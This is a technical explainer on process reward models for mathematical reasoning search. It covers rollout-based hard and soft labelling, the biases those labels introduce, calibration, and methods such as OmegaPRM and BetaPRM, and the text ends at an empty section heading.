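# Process reward models as estimates of success: how labelling and policy mismatch mislead search

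## What a process reward model predicts and how search uses it

A process reward model, or PRM, is a machine-learning model that scores the individual steps of a language model's reasoning. Language models solve more mathematics problems when they write out their working before the answer, and a model sampled several times on one problem produces different solutions, some right and some wrong. A search procedure can therefore generate many attempts and use PRM scores to drop weak ones early, leaving more computation for the rest. Most published measurements come from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and from open models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, which are well behind the strongest commercial systems.

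A solution consists of a problem and a series of steps, usually paragraphs separated by blank lines. The last step contains the answer. The problem and the steps written so far form a *prefix*. A language model and its sampling settings form a *policy*, which defines a probability distribution over the next step for any prefix. A *rollout* is one complete continuation, sampled from a prefix and checked against the known answer. The *success probability* of a prefix, $q$, is the probability that a given policy reaches the correct final answer from that prefix. Although $q$ can't be observed directly, the fraction of rollouts that succeed is an estimate of it.

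An experiment in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) shows how much $q$ can move within a single solution. It used solutions that Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model from Alibaba, had got wrong on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The experimenters cut each failed solution at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 rollouts from each cut. In the solutions that the paper plots, early prefixes still led to the right answer often. Then the rate dropped sharply and stayed low. (Sixteen rollouts give only a rough figure: if the true value is 0.5, the standard error is 0.125.)

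A PRM scores every step, whereas an *outcome reward model* gives one score to a finished solution and so could not have located that drop. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two at OpenAI, using models derived from GPT-4 and competition problems from a dataset called MATH. Human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. This produced PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. When the PRM chose among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and it beat both the outcome model and a simple majority vote at every number of samples tried. Because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at small scale on identical ones, and the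 model trained on step labels again did better. They attribute this to step labels showing where a mistake is, which a model trained on verdicts for whole solutions has to infer.

### How developers build and train a PRM

Most PRMs start out as ordinary language models. Developers add a small output layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of a step into a number, and then fine-tune the network on labelled steps. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score after step $t$ of a solution to problem $x$ as

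$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big),$$

where $s_{1:t}$ are the steps so far, $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (Some PRMs write a critique of the step before they score it. The survey calls these generative.)

Designs differ in where they read the score. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team replaced the next-token prediction layer with two linear layers and read the score at the last token of each step. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a special marker after every step and use the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" there as the score. In both designs the network processes text from left to right, so the score at step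 $t$ depends only on the prefix. A PRM can therefore score a partial solution, and one pass over a finished solution gives the scores of all its steps.

For training, each step $i$ carries a label $y_i$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad. The standard objective is binary cross-entropy, averaged over the $n$ labelled steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\Big].$$

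A step with label 1 adds 0.11 to the sum if its score is 0.9, and 2.30 if its score is 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more. If the same prefix appears many times in the training data, with label 1 a fraction $m$ of the time, its average loss is $-m\log r-(1-m)\log(1-r)$. The derivative with respect to $r$ is $(r-m)/\big(r(1-r)\big)$, which is zero at $r=m$. Given enough data and a large enough network, a PRM therefore learns the average label of each prefix, whatever procedure produced the labels. Squared error, the usual alternative, is minimized at the same point.

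Labels come from people, another language model acting as judge, or rollouts. A rollout-based *soft label* is the fraction of rollouts that succeed. A *hard label* is 0 or 1, and in the usual scheme it is 1 if any rollout succeeds. Whatever the source, labelling tends to stop at the first bad step. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows this convention because the correctness of a step that builds on a mistake is hard to define. Its label sequences are therefore all ones, or ones followed by a single zero. Zhang and colleagues likewise delete everything after the first step with label 0. A PRM trained this way is trained on few steps that follow a mistake, so its scores for such steps are largely extrapolation.

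### How search uses the scores

*Best-of-N* samples $N$ complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. Since a PRM produces one score per step, best-of-N needs a rule for combining them into a score for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, while *FunPRM* (2026), a PRM for computer code, averages them.

*Beam search* builds solutions one step at a time. In each round, the policy samples $M$ possible next steps for each of the $K$ current prefixes, the PRM scores the $K \times M$ longer prefixes, and the search keeps the $K$ highest-scoring ones for the next round.

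*Tree search* keeps a tree of prefixes and uses the scores to choose which to extend next, so it can return to a branch it had left.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, point out that beam search becomes best-of-N if every prefix gets exactly one continuation, because there is then nothing to discard until the solutions are complete. Best-of-N uses the PRM only to choose among solutions the policy has already written, whereas beam search and tree search also use its scores to decide which partial solutions the policy continues.

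### Three things a step score could mean

The literature uses "good step" in at least three senses. *Step correctness* is whether the step is valid in itself, regardless of what follows. *Viability* is whether the prefix has at least one correct completion. *Success probability* is $q$, which is defined only for a given policy.

An invented example shows the difference. A problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1000 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Prefix A starts going through the numbers ten at a time, crossing out multiples. Everything in it is correct and the method is sound, but the list is long and the model usually miscounts somewhere, so $q=0.15$. Prefix B sets up the standard inclusion–exclusion formula but gives the number of multiples of 3 as 330 instead of 333. The model usually recomputes that figure when it fills in the formula, so it reaches the right answer, 266, with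 probability $q=0.70$.

| Target | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | 1 | 0 |
| Viability | 1 | 1 |
| Success probability | 0.15 | 0.70 |

A perfect predictor of step correctness would keep A and discard B. If the search then samples one completion, it succeeds 15% of the time, compared with 70% if it had kept B. With four completions and a perfect way to recognise a right answer, the success rates are 48% from A and 99% from B. A perfect predictor of viability would not help the search choose between A and B.

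Both kinds of prefix occur with real models. Lightman and colleagues show a valid solution to a trigonometry problem that their model solved in only 0.1% of its attempts. The problem statement alone is a prefix with no wrong step and a $q$ of about 0.001. For the opposite case, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took correct write-ups of AIME solutions, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They then gave this text to a model as its own first reasoning step. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still reached the right answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% from the unaltered text. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%.

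Those errors were planted in otherwise sound reasoning, so the recovery rates may not hold for mistakes that models make on their own. Correct prefixes also did far better than incorrect ones, so step correctness does help predict success. In a related test on the 7-billion-parameter model's own first steps, Liao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between getting the right answer from the first step alone and getting it at the end. That correlation is high enough for a step-correctness score to be useful in search, but low enough to allow many cases like A and B.

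### Why viability says little about models that correct themselves

A search that discards only non-viable prefixes never throws away a solution. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) build their theory on viability in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, where the ideal verifier outputs 1 exactly when some continuation of a prefix satisfies the required constraints. In their toy example, the only acceptable output is a string of $D$ zeros, and the generator picks zeros and ones at random. On average, generating whole strings and checking them at the end takes $2^D D$ calls to the generator, while checking after every character takes $2D$. For a string of 20 characters, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

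Their experiments use balanced brackets and test cases for Python functions, where a wrong character stays in the output and can make every completion invalid. By contrast, in a mathematics solution graded on its final answer, the model can write that the last step was mistaken and continue from there. Any prefix, however confused, can thus be continued to the right answer if the length limit leaves room. Counting only the continuations that the policy could produce changes little, because a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every continuation some probability, though often a tiny one. Almost every prefix is therefore viable, so a viability label would almost always be 1 and could not guide a search.

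Viability is much more informative for a model that never revises what it has written, and it remains convenient for proofs. Joo and Klabjan use it to define when a search goes wrong: when it keeps a prefix from which no correct solution can follow. They leave the ideal score open, allowing either a transformed success probability or the correctness of all the steps so far.

### Which target the literature adopts

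Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct. They distinguish PRMs from *value models*, which predict whether the solution will come out right, and object to training PRMs on labels made for value models. Duan and colleagues also distinguish process rewards as judgements from process rewards as "Q-values" (the reinforcement learning term for the expected return of an action), and they favour judgements. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) take the same position in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, but acknowledge in a footnote that other papers define PRMs as value functions.

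This choice makes sense because whether a step is valid does not depend on which model will continue from it, so the label keeps its meaning when a new model is used. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning also earns no credit. Lightman and colleagues add that step labels have a safety benefit, because they directly reward a model for reasoning that people endorse and can read and check.

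Models that correct themselves strain this target as well. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that first-error labelling treats everything after a mistake as lost, although current reasoning models often find and repair their mistakes. Their alternative tracks whether the derivation as it stands contains an unresolved error. Each step has a probability $\alpha_t$ of breaking a sound derivation and a probability $\beta_t$ of repairing a broken one, so the probability that the derivation is sound after step $t$ is

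$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

This describes prefix B better, because B's score would fall at the slip and recover only once the model had written 333. A beam search that prunes immediately after the slip would still drop B, because the target does not account for corrections the model has yet to write.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) predicts success probability, defined as the probability that a named language model, continuing from the prefix, ends with a correct answer. Li and colleagues use the same target, as does *FunPRM* for code. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies it to agents, which make a series of decisions in an environment, and estimates the chance of eventual success after each action. The arithmetic of prefixes A and B supports this choice of target. If a search can continue from only one prefix, the one with the highest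 $q$ gives the best chance of a correct answer.

$q$ depends on the policy, but a PRM normally receives only the text of the prefix. Park and colleagues note that success depends on both the model and the inference method. If a search keeps pruning after the current step, the remaining steps no longer come from the policy alone, so the chance of success may differ from $q$.

Whether a rollout label counts as noise depends on what the process reward model is meant to predict. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) classes two kinds of label as noise: a high score for a wrong step that the model later corrects (prefix B), and a low score for a correct step after which the model fails (prefix A). Both labels are wrong if the goal is to find errors in reasoning, but right if the goal is to decide where to use the next rollout. Search on problems with checkable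 answers has the second goal, so the natural standard there is the probability of success under the model being searched. Step correctness is the better standard when the reasoning itself has to be sound.

### Ranking and calibration

A PRM's scores can rank prefixes correctly without being accurate probabilities. If it gives A 0.80 and B 0.95, it ranks them correctly but overstates both, A by a wide margin. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. If a PRM is calibrated, about 70% of continuations from prefixes with scores near 0.7 should succeed.

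Park and colleagues observe that best-of-N and beam search depend only on how candidates are ranked. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true success probability therefore selects the same candidates when each has a single score, but it may not when a rule combines several scores per candidate. For example, suppose one solution has step scores of 0.95 and 0.40 and another has 0.70 and 0.70. The second has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.675. Squaring every score preserves the order of the step scores, but gives the first solution the higher average, 0.53 to 0.49.

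Calibration becomes indispensable once a system uses the score to decide how much to compute. To get at least one correct completion with probability $C$, from a prefix whose success probability is $p$, a system needs about

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

independent samples, rounded up, a formula that Park and colleagues use to set the sampling budget for each problem. For $C=0.95$, prefix B needs 3 samples and prefix A needs 19. If the PRM had put A at 0.50, the formula would have asked for 5, and the real chance of a correct completion among them would have been 56%. Errors in this direction are the ones to worry about, since Park and colleagues found that PRM scores often run too high. The same goes for any rule with a fixed threshold, such as giving up on a problem when the score falls below 0.2.

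Two measures of calibration recur in this literature. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between prediction $r_i$ and outcome $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-y_i)^2.$$

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by size. In each bin it takes the gap between the average prediction $\bar r_b$ and the average outcome $\bar y_b$, and weights that gap by the number of predictions $n_b$ in the bin:

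$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar r_b-\bar y_b\big|.$$

Lower is better for both, and Park and colleagues point out a weakness in each. The Brier score does not normally reach zero even for perfect predictions, because a prefix with $q=0.7$ still fails 30% of the time. ECE is zero for perfect predictions, but also for a useless predictor that always outputs the average. Consider a test set made up of A and B in equal numbers. A PRM that outputs the true values, 0.15 and 0.70, has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.169. One that outputs 0.425 for both cannot tell A from B, yet its ECE is also 0. Only its Brier score, 0.244, is worse. A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that a PRM will help a search.

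Measuring either one for a PRM takes many rollouts. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 rollouts from every test prefix and compared the PRM's scores with the fraction that succeeded.

### Where the error comes from

If success probability is the standard, the error of a score $r$ on a given prefix is its distance from the success probability of the *guided policy*, the model whose reasoning the PRM steers or selects. Call that probability $q_2$. The training labels often come from a different model, the *labelling policy*, with its own success probability $q_1$ from the same prefix. Qiao and colleagues split the error at that point:

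$$r-q_2 = (r-q_1) + (q_1-q_2).$$

They call $r-q_1$ "PRM uncertainty" and $q_1-q_2$ "policy uncertainty". In their formulation the labels are success fractions, whose average is $q_1$, so a well-trained PRM heads towards $q_1$ and two terms are enough. With hard labels it heads somewhere else, since training pulls $r$ towards the average label. Let $m$ be the expected label for the prefix, that is, the average over many repetitions of the labelling procedure. Splitting $r-q_1$ at $m$ gives three terms:

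$$r-q_2 = \underbrace{(r-m)}_{\text{learning error}} + \underbrace{(m-q_1)}_{\text{labelling bias}} + \underbrace{(q_1-q_2)}_{\text{policy mismatch}}.$$

Learning error is anything that keeps a PRM from predicting its own labels correctly on average, such as too little data, chance variation in individual labels, a network that is too small, or problems unlike those in training. More and better training can reduce it. Labelling bias would remain even with unlimited training data, because it comes from the rule that turns rollouts into labels or from systematic faults in checking the rollouts. Soft labels with accurate checking remove it. Policy mismatch would remain even with perfect labels, unless the labelling and guided policies are equally likely to succeed from the prefix.

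Suppose that a stronger model labels prefix A and succeeds from it with probability $q_1=0.40$, while the guided model succeeds with probability $q_2=0.15$. At least one of eight rollouts from the stronger model will almost certainly succeed, so the expected hard label is $m=0.98$. If the PRM outputs 0.90, its total error is 0.75, made up of a learning error of −0.08, a labelling bias of 0.58 and a policy mismatch of 0.25. The learning error partly cancels the other two, so better training would make this score less accurate. On other prefixes, the three errors can add up instead. An error that raised the scores of all competing prefixes by the same amount would not change their order, so the ranking depends on how the total error varies among them.

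With human labels there is no labelling policy and hence no $q_1$, and the last two terms merge:

$$r-q_2 = (r-m) + (m-q_2).$$

Here $m$ is the probability that a labeller marks the step as correct. For careful labellers, $m$ is close to 1 on prefix A and close to 0 on prefix B, so $m-q_2$ is about 0.85 for A and −0.70 for B. More careful labelling cannot close these gaps, because labellers judge whether the step is correct, while the search needs an estimate of $q_2$.

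## Turning rollouts into binary labels

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers use a language model and an answer key instead. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) set the pattern by training a PRM for mathematics without human annotation. A developer samples a solution to a problem with a known answer, cuts it after every step, and has the labelling policy write $k$ rollouts (often eight) from each cut. If $j$ of them succeed, the soft label is $j/k$, and the hard label is 1 if $j>0$ and 0 otherwise.

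If a five-step solution ends in a wrong answer, its last prefix gets the label 0 without any rollouts, because that prefix is already the finished solution.

| Prefix ends after | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Step 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Step 5 | none needed | 0 | 0 |

The soft labels drop at step 4, where something went badly wrong. The hard labels don't drop until step 5, so they give step 4 the same label as step 1.

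*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) justifies the hard rule on the grounds that a prefix in a logical argument should count as correct as long as any rollout from it is correct. On this view, a real mistake makes the right answer unreachable, so one correct rollout shows that the prefix contains no such mistake. The rule therefore tests whether the prefix is viable, with $k$ attempts to find a correct completion.

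*Math-Shepherd* used eight rollouts per step and trained its PRM on hard labels for convenience. It also compared hard and soft labels with human labels for 160 steps. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and became less accurate with more, while soft labels kept improving. The human labels recorded whether each step was correct, but hard labels also get worse with more rollouts when they are judged against success probability.

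### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Rollouts from every step add up quickly. In *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 180,000 solutions with an average of 7.8 steps and eight rollouts per step, or about 11 million rollouts, each a complete piece of reasoning.

Luo and colleagues, at Google, developed OmegaPRM, an algorithm that labels steps with fewer rollouts. Since labelling usually stops at the first bad step, the algorithm looks for that step by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples rollouts from its midpoint. If any succeed, it assumes the first half is sound and searches the second half. If all fail, it searches the first half. In the paper's illustration, a quarter of the rollouts from step 4 succeed, then half of those from step 6, then none from step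 7, so step 7 is the first error. With $k$ rollouts per check, a solution of $M$ steps needs about $k\log_2 M$ rollouts instead of $kM$. For 16 steps and eight rollouts per check, that is 32 instead of 128.

The search relies on success becoming impossible at some step and staying impossible. If the model can repair its mistakes, rollouts that start after an error may still succeed. The search then moves past that error and finds a step where rollouts stop succeeding, which may not be the first mistake. The search can also go wrong by chance. Eight rollouts from a prefix with $q=0.1$ all fail 43% of the time, and with $q=0.3$ they do so 6% of the time. A single such result sends the search into the wrong half, where every step it could return is too early.

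OmegaPRM saves further by keeping its rollouts. Every failed rollout is another wrong solution that the algorithm can search, and because rollouts from one prefix share their opening, the results form a tree. To choose the next rollout to search, the algorithm gives each one a value of

$$0.5^{\,1-\hat q}\times 0.9^{\,\ell/500},$$

where $\hat q$ is the fraction of successes from the prefix where the rollout began and $\ell$ is its length in tokens. It then adds a bonus for prefixes that it has seldom visited. A 500-token failure from a prefix with $\hat q=0.75$ has a value of 0.76, compared with 0.49 for one from a prefix with $\hat q=0.125$. The algorithm thus favours wrong answers that followed a promising start, since Luo and colleagues expect a PRM to learn most from mistakes that the model should have avoided.

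For the same computing budget, labelling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million. Many of OmegaPRM's labels belong to overlapping prefixes of the same problem, so they carry less than 75 times the information. Luo and colleagues trained a PRM on a random 1.5 million of them and tested it by weighted majority voting, in which each sampled solution votes for its answer with a weight equal to its PRM score. With 64 samples per problem from Gemini Pro, Google's commercial model, this solved 69.4% of MATH500, the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues had used. An unweighted vote solved 67.2%, so the paper's headline improvement, from 51% to 69.4%, comes mostly from voting. A vote weighted by a PRM trained on step-by-step labels from the same Gemini model also solved 67.2%. With Gemma 2 27B, an open model, the vote weighted by the OmegaPRM-trained PRM solved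 58.2%, the unweighted vote 54.7%, and the vote weighted by the PRM trained on step-by-step labels 55.2%.

### What training on hard labels converges to

With enough data, cross-entropy training moves a PRM's score towards the average label of each prefix. Let $q$ be the success probability under the labelling policy. The number of successes $j$ then follows a binomial distribution with mean $kq$, so the average soft label is exactly $q$. A hard label is 0 only if all $k$ rollouts fail, which happens with probability $(1-q)^k$. The average hard label is therefore

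$$m_{\text{hard}} = 1-(1-q)^k.$$

| True $q$ | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.997 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With one rollout, the hard and soft labels are the same, and neither is biased. Each further rollout raises the average hard label further above $q$, and it approaches 1 for every viable prefix as the number of rollouts grows. At $k=8$, the labelling bias peaks at 0.65, for prefixes with $q$ near 0.26. A PRM trained well on these labels would score a prefix 0.5 when the labelling policy succeeds from it only 8% of the time.

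The formula is also the probability that at least one of $k$ independent samples succeeds. A hard label would therefore be the right target for a system that sampled $k$ completions from the chosen prefix and could identify a correct one. Ordinary search prunes after every step instead, and it needs the PRM because it can't identify correct answers.

Because $1-(1-q)^k$ rises with $q$, a PRM that learned it perfectly for every prefix would still rank all prefixes correctly. But some of the differences it would have to learn are very small. With $k=8$, prefixes with $q=0.5$ and $q=0.9$ have average hard labels of 0.996 and 1.000, so a learning error of half a percentage point is enough to swap them. The slope of the curve, $k(1-q)^{k-1}$, falls from 8 at $q=0$ to 0.06 at $q=0.5$, and hard labels stretch differences below about $q=0.26$ and compress those above it. They can separate prefixes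 about as well as soft labels do on problems that the labelling policy rarely solves, since $j$ is nearly always 0 or 1 there, but they lose almost all the information from the rollouts on problems that it often solves.

Luo and colleagues compared soft and hard labels by training a PRM on each and testing how accurately it classified individual steps. The soft-label PRM reached 70.1% and the hard-label PRM 63.3%. A third PRM, trained to predict which of two next steps was better, reached 64.2%. The test set was small, and accuracy at classifying steps is only indirect evidence of how well the scores track $q$.

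### How hard labels can reverse a ranking

The ordering guarantee applies to individual prefixes, but a real PRM can't distinguish all of them. It gives prefixes it can't distinguish roughly the same score, which is the average of their labels.

Suppose that, on some type of problem, the model either enumerates cases or quotes a formula from memory. Enumeration always has $q=0.2$. The formula is right 40% of the time. When it is right, $q=0.9$; otherwise, $q=0$. The PRM can distinguish the two approaches but can't check whether the formula is right.

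| Group | Average $q$ | Average hard label, $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration: $q$ always 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Formula: $q=0.9$ in 40% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

A search that follows the hard-label scores chooses enumeration and succeeds 20% of the time, whereas the formula would succeed 36% of the time. The hard labels reverse the order because $1-(1-q)^k$ is concave in $q$, so variation in $q$ within a group lowers the group's average hard label. If every formula prefix had $q=0.36$, the group would score 0.97 instead of 0.40. Soft labels rank the two correctly because they average to 0.20 for enumeration and 0.36 for the formula, regardless of the variation.

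A larger network would correct this error if it could check the formula, but more training data would not, because the PRM has already learned the average label of each group. The error seems most likely at early steps, where the text contains little evidence of whether an approach will work.

### Sampling noise in soft labels

Soft labels have no bias, but with few rollouts they are noisy. The standard error of $j/k$ is

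$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{k}},$$

which for eight rollouts is 0.18 at $q=0.5$ and 0.11 at $q=0.1$ or $0.9$. Halving it takes four times as many rollouts. A prefix with $q=0.5$ gets a label of 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, 29% of the time. If one prefix has $q=0.4$ and another $q=0.6$, eight rollouts from each put them in the wrong order 14% of the time and tie them another 14%.

This noise does not change what the PRM converges to, because the average soft label is $q$ for any number of rollouts. Cross-entropy is also linear in the label, so the loss on one soft label equals the average loss on its $k$ rollouts, each labelled 0 or 1. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore take eight rollouts from each prefix or one rollout from eight times as many prefixes without introducing bias.

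In practice the data are limited, and a large network can partly memorise its training labels, including their noise. This noise then becomes learning error, so the scores scatter around $q$ and would scatter differently if the labelling were repeated.

The amount of scatter depends on the values of $q$ in the data. Sun and colleagues found that the labels in their training set, whose solutions came from Llemma, an open 7-billion-parameter model, cluster near 0 and 1, where noise is small. Uncertain values were most common at early steps and became rarer towards the end of a solution, so the noise is worst where a search makes its first choices.

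They also suspected that label noise caused an odd result. Among verifiers built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained only on final answers, whose labels contain no sampling noise, picked a correct solution out of 128 for 31.2% of MATH500 problems, against 30.6% for one trained on every step. But with verifiers built on DeepSeekMath-7B, step-level training reached 24.4% and final-answer training only 13.2%, so noise can't be the whole explanation. In beam search, where the verifier scores partial solutions, step-level training was better with both base models.

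### Learning from counts instead of fractions

A soft label of 0.5 could come from one success in two rollouts or eight in sixteen, and standard training treats the two alike. BetaPRM, the model that Li and colleagues propose, learns from the counts. At each step it predicts a whole distribution for $q$, taken from the Beta family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. One output, $\mu$, is the mean of the distribution and serves as the usual score. The other, the concentration $\kappa$, is large when the distribution is narrow. With $a=\mu\kappa$ and $b=(1-\mu)\kappa$, the predicted probability of seeing $j$ successes in $k$ rollouts is

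$$P(j\mid k) = \binom{k}{j}\frac{B(j+a,\;k-j+b)}{B(a,b)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. Training maximises this probability for the observed counts. The loss also contains a penalty for high $\kappa$ at steps where $\mu$ is far from the observed fraction.

If $\kappa$ is very large, the formula reduces to the ordinary binomial, and training on it is the same as soft-label training with the loss multiplied by $k$, so anything BetaPRM adds must come from $\kappa$. With 16 rollouts, enumeration prefixes typically produce about three successes, while formula prefixes produce either none or about 14. A soft-label PRM learns only the average success rates, 0.20 and 0.36. BetaPRM can also learn that success rates vary widely within the formula group, where the Beta distribution that matches the mean and spread has $\kappa=0.19$ and a standard deviation of 0.44. A small theoretical drawback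 is that when the true spread of $q$ does not have the shape of a Beta distribution, as here, the best-fitting $\mu$ need not equal the average $q$ exactly, whereas with cross-entropy on soft labels it always does.

Li and colleagues needed a dataset that recorded counts, and the only public one they knew of was VisualPRM400K, which has 16 rollouts per prefix. Its problems include images, so all their results are for models that process both images and text. They compared BetaPRM with a PRM trained on soft labels from the same data. Each PRM chose among 16 InternVL2.5-8B solutions for each problem in four benchmarks. The table gives the average improvement over a single sampled solution, in percentage points.

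| Model the PRM is built on | Standard PRM | BetaPRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 7.75 | 9.04 | 1.29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.00 | 8.46 | 1.46 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4.58 | 7.95 | 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.45 | 9.11 | 2.66 |

The baseline already used soft labels, so these gains don't come from avoiding the bias of hard ones. They combine the effects of a new PRM and a new selection rule. The standard PRM picked the solution with the highest average score, while BetaPRM's rule also subtracted a penalty for each step with high uncertainty. On a separate test of finding wrong steps, the two kinds of PRM were about equal, with differences between −0.6 and +1.2 points in the F1 score (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms). This suggests that the uncertainty penalty contributed more to the gains than better scores did.

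The uncertainty estimates can also determine how many solutions to sample. Li and colleagues' adaptive procedure starts with four solutions and calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic score for each. If the leading solution's pessimistic score is higher than every other solution's optimistic score, the procedure stops. Otherwise it takes the other solution with the highest optimistic score, cuts it at the first step that looks weak (or, if none does, at the most uncertain step), and samples four new continuations from there. It repeats these steps up to a limit of 16 solutions.

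Compared with always sampling 16 candidates, the procedure used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate on all four benchmarks with both PRMs tested. On MathVision, for example, BetaPRM built on InternVL2.5-8B went from 25.0% to 26.3% with 30% fewer tokens. Some of these gains are tiny. The OlympiadBench scores are consistent with a test of 150 problems, so the reported 1.3-point improvement amounts to two problems. The extra accuracy came from stopping early. When Li and colleagues switched that off, the procedure did no better than ordinary best-of-16 on any benchmark, which they attribute to additional candidates that can distract an imperfect PRM.

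The learned $\kappa$ mattered. An ordinary PRM can supply a crude uncertainty estimate, $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which depends only on the score. Using this estimate instead of the learned one reduced accuracy on MathVision from 26.0% to 22.4% and increased token use.

### Getting more out of the same rollouts

A solution with rollouts at every step contains information that standard labelling ignores. The success probability of a prefix is the average of the success probabilities after its possible next steps, weighted by how likely the policy is to write each one. Rollouts from the next step therefore also give an unbiased estimate for the current one. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, use this to mix the two estimates:

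$$\hat q_{\text{mix}} = c\,\hat q_t+(1-c)\,\hat q_{t+1}.$$

The second estimate is noisier, because the solution contains only one of the many next steps that the policy could have written. If $v$ is the variance of the success probability across possible next steps, the variance of the mixture is

$$c^2\,\frac{q(1-q)}{k}+(1-c)^2\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{k}+\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)v\right].$$

At $q=0.5$ and $k=8$, if the next step typically moves the success probability by 0.1, the best choice of $c$ makes eight rollouts as precise as about 14. If the step typically moves it by 0.3, eight rollouts become as precise as about 10. The benefit in the paper's simulation is also roughly two extra rollouts. In practice $v$ is unknown, so the method estimates it from the verifier's predictions, tries several values of $c$, and keeps the original label if none seems to help.

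The mixture is unbiased only if the next step is a fair sample from the policy. Solutions that OmegaPRM selects because they ended in a wrong answer would bias the estimate downward, since their next steps are worse than average.

The measured gains are uneven. Sun and colleagues had verifiers choose one of 32 solutions from Llemma-7B. With a verifier built on DeepSeekMath-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 23.6% to 25.8%. Fixing $c$ at 0.9 also produced 25.8%, so the elaborate choice of $c$ was not essential there. With a verifier built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy stayed at 29.0%. In beam search, accuracy rose by 0.8 points with the DeepSeekMath verifier and 1.4 points with the Qwen verifier.

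The structural-prior paper from the same group keeps the rollout labels but changes what the verifier predicts. Eight rollouts can produce only nine fractions, from 0/8 to 8/8, so the network outputs a probability for each, and the score is the average of the fractions weighted by those probabilities. In one version, training compares only that average with the soft label. In the other, Sun and colleagues train the network to match a bell curve centred on the observed fraction $\hat q$, with variance $\hat q(1-\hat q)/k$, so that a label of 4/8 also gives some weight to 3/8 and 5/8. When verifiers chose among 128 solutions, the bell-curve version raised accuracy on MATH500 from 24.4% to 26.4% with DeepSeekMath-7B and from 30.6% to 31.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In beam search with eight beams, the gain was 0.8 points with DeepSeekMath-7B and zero with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

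This bell curve has zero variance at 0/8 and 8/8, which implies complete certainty about the label. But a prefix with $q=0.1$ has a 43% chance of producing 0/8, and most labels in this dataset are at these extremes.

With either method, selection still falls well short of the best possible result. At least one of the 128 Llemma solutions was correct for 49.6% of the problems, but the best verifier in either paper selected a correct one for 31.8%. Label noise probably accounts for only a small part of that gap, although these experiments reduced the noise without eliminating it.

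### Spending rollouts where the estimate is uncertain

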